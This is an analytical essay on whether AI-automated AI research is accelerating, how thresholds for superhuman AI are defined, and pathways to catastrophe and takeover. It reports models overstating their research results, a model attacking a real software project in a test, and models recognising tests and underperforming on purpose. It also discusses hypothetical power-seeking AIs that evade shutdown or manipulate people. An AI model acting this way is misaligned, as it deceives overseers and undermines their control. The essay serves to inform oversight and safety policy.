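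It is also unclear from the record why the loss began to fall faster. AI research assistants may have been the cause, or OpenAI may have begun to use earlier gains that it had been slow to adopt. Pachocki nevertheless thinks that pretraining could see an avalanche of advances like the one in mathematics, conceivably as soon as 2027. Pretraining research does resemble mathematics in one important way, because researchers can tell clearly from the loss whether a new method works. However, checking a proof takes almost no compute, while measuring the loss of a large model requires training it first.

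### Research that agents could not do

AI does much worse at carrying out a research project from beginning to end. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose models that had never seen the paper on this method and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

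The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results, which is a serious fault when each experiment builds on the last. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

One training method is a small sample, and AI companies have stronger models internally than the ones they release. Still, the failures fit METR's finding that AI does not yet make major contributions to model training on its own. They are also compatible with a doubling of progress, because an agent that writes good code but misjudges its own findings can save months of work if a person chooses the question and throws out the bad results. Without that person, the agent might spend those months on the wrong idea. A company's research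 can therefore speed up a great deal before its agents can work without researchers, and the speed-up alone doesn't show how close the agents are to that point.

### Thorstad's case against sustained self-improvement

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop could keep accelerating for long. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating through many rounds, not just a brief burst of rapid progress, and identifies several obstacles. Good ideas become harder to find, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and chips need energy and give off heat. Ability also tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, decades of exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains in the strength of chess programs.

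There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the doubling of chip density took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. Eighteenfold growth is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period, so r for chips, as defined above, was close to 5. That did not cause an explosion because denser chips didn't design their own successors. With fully automated AI research, AI systems would design theirs, so whether an explosion followed would depend on r for AI software, which nobody knows well.

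A better objection is that ability grows slowly. If each doubling of software efficiency adds the same modest amount of skill, ten doublings add only ten times that amount, even if they happen within 27 months. Whether that is enough depends on how far AI is from surpassing the best human researchers. If it needs only three more doublings, it will get there soon, but if it needs fifty, it may run into physical limits first.

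Thorstad's conclusion is therefore compatible with AI crossing the threshold quickly. He argues against the claim that growth will continue until AI is vastly more intelligent than people, but the threshold requires only that AI outperform them. The loop could speed up progress for two years before ideas and computing power ran out, and AI could have passed the threshold by then.

### Forecasts after the METR report

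The report led several forecasters to change their views. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the effect of AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the extra speed in METR's figure of 1.9 gives about the same number. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland's group gave a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

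All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI, in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at 35 to 65 percent before 2028. They used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
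| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI causes a 1.7-fold speed-up by now | February 2027 (median) |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods draw on recent data from a single company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's 80 percent figure is too high, the same error would make several of the dates too early. Lifland and colleagues also say they are still unsure why their model was so wrong about 2026.

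They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though that could happen. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, while METR's team was at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Cotra's extrapolation gives an even shorter timeline. Superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, with each gain in capability speeding up the next. Cotra calls this the naive extrapolation. In May, before any of this evidence was public, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that there was at least a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

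### How far labour can stand in for everything else

Those who expect the loop to keep accelerating and those who doubt it differ mainly in how far they assume additional AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, computing and human judgement. If it can do so almost fully, r only has to exceed 1, and Cotra's extrapolation is roughly right. With the square-root formula, r has to exceed 2, and progress after full automation might be fast without accelerating much. At the other extreme, where every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, extra researchers achieve nothing.

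METR's result counts against strong versions of the bottleneck argument, which imply that adding labour without faster growth in training compute should make little difference. As Davidson observes, Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace this way. Bottlenecks might still appear later. A company with ten times the labour may find that it has been running too few experiments and make up for it by choosing them more carefully, but at a hundred times the labour, choosing more carefully may bring no further gain.

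Davidson's position falls between the others. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress never accelerated further. In the table of doublings, a threefold speed-up with r at 1 would shorten the sixty months to twenty.

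CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, described the disagreement before the evidence arrived. Some people expect full automation, while others regard AI as a mundane extension of existing research software. The eightfold rise in code is consistent with both views, because a compiler also lets programmers produce far more without replacing any of them. A better test would hold computing fixed and vary the labour. An AI company could give two similar teams the same chips for six months, allow one team ten times as many agents, and compare the improvements they find.

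### From AI research to other domains

If the loop produces an AI that outperforms every human AI researcher, that AI would be superhuman in one profession, but the threshold requires nearly all of them. The AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027 but is far less sure that TED-AI will arrive by the end of that year, so it allows for some delay between the two.

There are good reasons to expect much of the gain to spread to other fields. AI researchers develop better training methods, and a method that lets a model learn from fewer examples would help it learn law or accounting as well as programming. They could also build the training tasks that other fields lack, such as thousands of simulated negotiations with a way to score them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares the growth of human research effort, about 4 percent a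 year, with the growth of the effort that AI systems can supply, which it estimated at about 25-fold a year. If the two were equal one year and both trends continued, total research effort would be 13 times as large a year later.

However, it predicts that the effects would be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, since researchers there can make a lot of progress through reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive, as with the two-year heart drug trial.

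The measurements have the same bias. AECI covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely those scores track real-world ability. OpenAI's loss record comes from a sample of computer code. A model that predicts that code slightly better than its predecessor is probably a better programmer, but this is poor evidence about whether it can calm an angry customer or run a hospital ward.

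Many copies of an AI system can collect data at once in a domain that lacks it. A thousand copies could each negotiate a small contract this month and share what they learned, giving the next model more experience than any human dealmaker has. But they could not learn this month whether two companies that merged today will still be profitable in five years. When results come this late, faster AI research would shorten the wait only if the AI could learn to predict them from earlier signs.

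## Where catastrophic risk begins, and whether the crossing would be noticed

Carlsmith divides the path from capable AI to catastrophe into six steps, so readers can check how many depend on broad superhuman ability.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021, Carlsmith asked how likely it was that all of the following would hold by 2070. Each step assumes the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, the three properties that make an AI's pursuit of goals a serious matter.
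2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
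6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Steps 3 to 5 concern misaligned systems, which behave in unintended ways because of a problem with their objectives. Suppose a company wants healthier patients and trains an AI by rewarding it for every heart drug that regulators approve. The AI might end up pursuing approvals rather than health. It could get more approvals if it controlled the trial records, and more still if nobody could inspect its work or switch it off. Such power helps with almost any objective, so AIs with very different goals could all have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people containing it.

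| Step | Needs broad superhuman ability? | Needs goal-seeking? | Needs misaligned goals? | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | no, superiority in some powerful fields is enough | yes | no | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | no | yes | no | 80% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | no | yes | yes | 40% |
| 4. Damaging power-seeking | no | yes | yes | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | no, but it makes this step much more likely | yes | yes | 40% |
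| 6. Existential catastrophe | no | no | no, this is a judgement of value | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Treating them as certain and keeping the other four estimates also gives about 10 percent.

None of the steps strictly requires AI to be broadly superhuman. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for capability below AGI and superintelligence, and low enough to include some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He had yet to hear of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. Broad superiority matters most at step 5, because people could no longer fall back on fields where they are stronger.

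Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control, though. As Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. And people could react between steps 4 and 5. A trillion dollars of damage would be hard to overlook, and governments might shut the systems down, if they still could.

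### The argument that catastrophe is almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue for a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how developers make AI. Nobody writes goals into a modern model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy the drives it picked up in training in ways that have nothing to do with human welfare. It would have uses for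 the energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival.

They add that there would be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work the first time they are used on a system that could take over.

In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares treat steps 3 to 5 as close to certain once superintelligence exists. But multiplying even high probabilities gives a noticeably lower one. Someone who took the first two steps for granted and gave each of the other four 95 percent would arrive at 81 percent. Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of calculation, because people rarely give any single step a probability near 100 percent, so almost anything looks unlikely once they have divided it into enough steps. That is a fair warning about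 the method, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about the steps themselves.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that experience with weaker systems will not carry over. If AI crosses the threshold over several years, developers will see many slightly weaker systems go wrong first and can correct their methods each time. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system that can predict it would lose a conflict with humans has a reason to behave well until it would win, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. The strength of that reply depends on whether researchers can identify a model's goals without relying on its behaviour, which they can currently do only in part. The evolution analogy gives a reason to expect some mismatch between a model's goals and what it was trained for, but it is much weaker evidence that the mismatch would be fatal, because developers, unlike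 evolution, can choose what they train for and inspect the results along the way.

### Danger before the threshold

The argument from Yudkowsky and Soares concerns systems far above human level. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no more capable than people could be enough if there were very many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just trained the first human-level AI can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies:

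number of copies for one year = operations used in training / operations one copy uses in a year.

For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the developer could use as much computation as training took to run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million. The copies would not need bodies at first, because they could earn money, break into computers and pay or persuade people to act for them.

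The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and each copy needed as much compute to run as before, there would be about 32,000 copies, the staff of one large company. The copies would also have to pursue the same goal and coordinate without anyone noticing, on chips that people own and can switch off. Copies of one model would, however, probably share the same faults. Whether this counts as danger before the threshold depends on whether one compares people with a single copy or with the whole group. Each copy is only human-level, but 320 million of them working together might outperform every human organisation, in which case the group has already crossed the threshold.

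Superiority in one decisive field is a clearer case. A system could be hopeless at running a hospital and still break into the computers that control a country's electricity. Its human opponents might not find out in time to use their strengths in other fields. A system that helps people do harm needs no goals of its own. A terrorist group that used a narrow biological model to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe even if none of Carlsmith's steps about misaligned AI occurred.

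Systems well below the threshold have already pursued goals in harmful ways. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm. Present systems seem unable to turn such behaviour into a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low.

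### Why extinction might come later

However, AIs that killed everyone while they still depended on people would also destroy themselves, so if they could plan that far ahead and wanted to survive, they would wait.

But takeover doesn't require extinction. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. They could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or threatening people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. Cotra therefore warns against delaying safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient. Depending on people also restrains an AI only if it cares whether it survives. That dependence would not stop an AI from releasing a pathogen by mistake, or a person from releasing one on purpose.

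Investigators can look for steps an AI takes to become less dependent on people. Cotra notes that an AI attempting a takeover today would have to take such steps, for example by acquiring computers that nobody else controls.

### Whether anyone would notice

The public might not see the first system past the threshold, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and known to outsiders only from Anthropic's risk report. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic continues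 to build and use such models itself, the pause will widen the gap between the models it has and those outsiders can test.

That gap has already misled people. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. The argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Even METR, an invited evaluator, did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

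Testing the right model may not be enough either, because models increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 60 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real. The testers would see misbehaviour in 4 percent of tests, less than half the true rate. A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, may be better at acting covertly, and may change suddenly as they get larger. Anthropic still judged strong covert abilities unlikely. Ordinary measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment and colleagues found when they updated METR's tests.

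As AI nears the line, people may also disagree about what would count as crossing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several dates that forecasters tend to run together, including when a system with certain abilities exists, when AI has taken over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when AIs are visibly in charge. Human decisions could stop affecting the outcome well before AIs are visibly in charge, and Mowshowitz expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually rather than at a single moment. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for expecting a continuous takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A government that waited for visible signs of takeover before considering a pause would probably be too late.

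### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One of them, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, is the best example of how hard it is to tell when a threshold has been crossed, even one defined in advance.

The definition has changed over time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 wording, which had two alternative conditions. Either AI could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic then made these two separate thresholds with different safeguards.

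Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the version now in force. One way to meet it is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve, with these conditions:

- Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.
- The new pace is twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it sustained without that help.
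- AI's part in the research plausibly explains a substantial share of the increase.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on the baseline. If models had improved by 10 points a year on average and by 14 a year in their best sustained stretch, doubling the average would take 20 points in a year and doubling the best stretch would take 28. A year with 24 points of progress would count as a doubling only against the average.

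METR (2026) had criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. It accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which seems to have happened.

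By November, people looking at much the same evidence had reached different verdicts:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR | the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the "early warning threshold" |
| 6 November | Cotra | the acceleration threshold appears to have been crossed already |
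| 9 November | Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model has not met the threshold, though the company is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | the company has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

Zinner treats METR's early warning threshold and the acceleration threshold as the same. On that reading, METR and Cotra differ mainly in how confident they are and which date they are judging. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version, was judging the situation in the autumn. The last two rows of the table are also compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

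In late October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would have more than doubled in the almost four months from 15 July to 10 November. This was a favourable case because the standard was numerical, the company had all its own data, and outside evaluators had unusual access. The threshold for broadly superhuman AI covers nearly every domain, and no single organisation holds the data for it.

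It is also encouraging that Anthropic could declare the threshold met without waiting for benchmark scores to prove it, because the policy counts expected acceleration. But outsiders can't check the judgement. Zinner reports that the company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and that it withheld forecasts METR had seen.

### An early trigger or continuous tracking

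One response to this uncertainty is a trigger set well below the danger point. Developers agree in advance that when a measurement reaches some level, they will stop or add safeguards. The level has to allow for the time people need to notice the crossing and prepare:

trigger = danger level / 2^((preparation + delay) / doubling time).

Purely for illustration, suppose that danger begins at a time horizon of 1,000 hours and that safeguards take six months to prepare.

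| Doubling time | Trigger if people notice at once | Trigger if they notice four months late |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 315 hours | 146 hours |
| 1.8 months | 99 hours | 21 hours |

The best public models have reached about 40 hours, which is still below a trigger of 146 hours. But if progress doubled in speed, the trigger would need to be 21 hours, and the models would already have passed it. A trigger chosen for one pace of progress can therefore be much too high for a faster one. The calculation also requires a danger level, which nobody knows and which a single measurement may not capture.

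A low trigger can also hold back useful medicine or software for months to prevent a danger that was not there, and after a few such alarms people will be less inclined to obey the next one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would like them to honour it anyway. Competition makes honouring a threshold harder. In its policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans for itself, but Zinner reports that the company says it cannot commit to following them alone.

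The alternative is to track capabilities and safeguards continuously and adjust as they change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of this approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its assessment of the risks from agents working inside their companies. Tracking doesn't require agreement on a danger point, and evaluators can notice warning signs that nobody thought to write into a rule. But it requires permanent access to company secrets, and companies can withhold information from the public. Many of the available measurements describe research that finished months ago. Tracking also doesn't commit anyone to act, and if every monthly report shows a small increase, stopping may never seem clearly justified.

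The two can work together if evaluators track many signs and several of those signs trigger actions agreed beforehand. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with elements of both. Evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as an employee, and speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

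A speed limit would lengthen the doubling time in the formula. Slowing progress from a doubling every 1.8 months to one every 3.6 months would raise the trigger in the example from 21 hours to 146, so developers could safely go further before stopping. It would also give evaluators more time between model generations. But enforcing the limit would require measuring the pace of progress inside each company, which Anthropic and METR have just shown is difficult.
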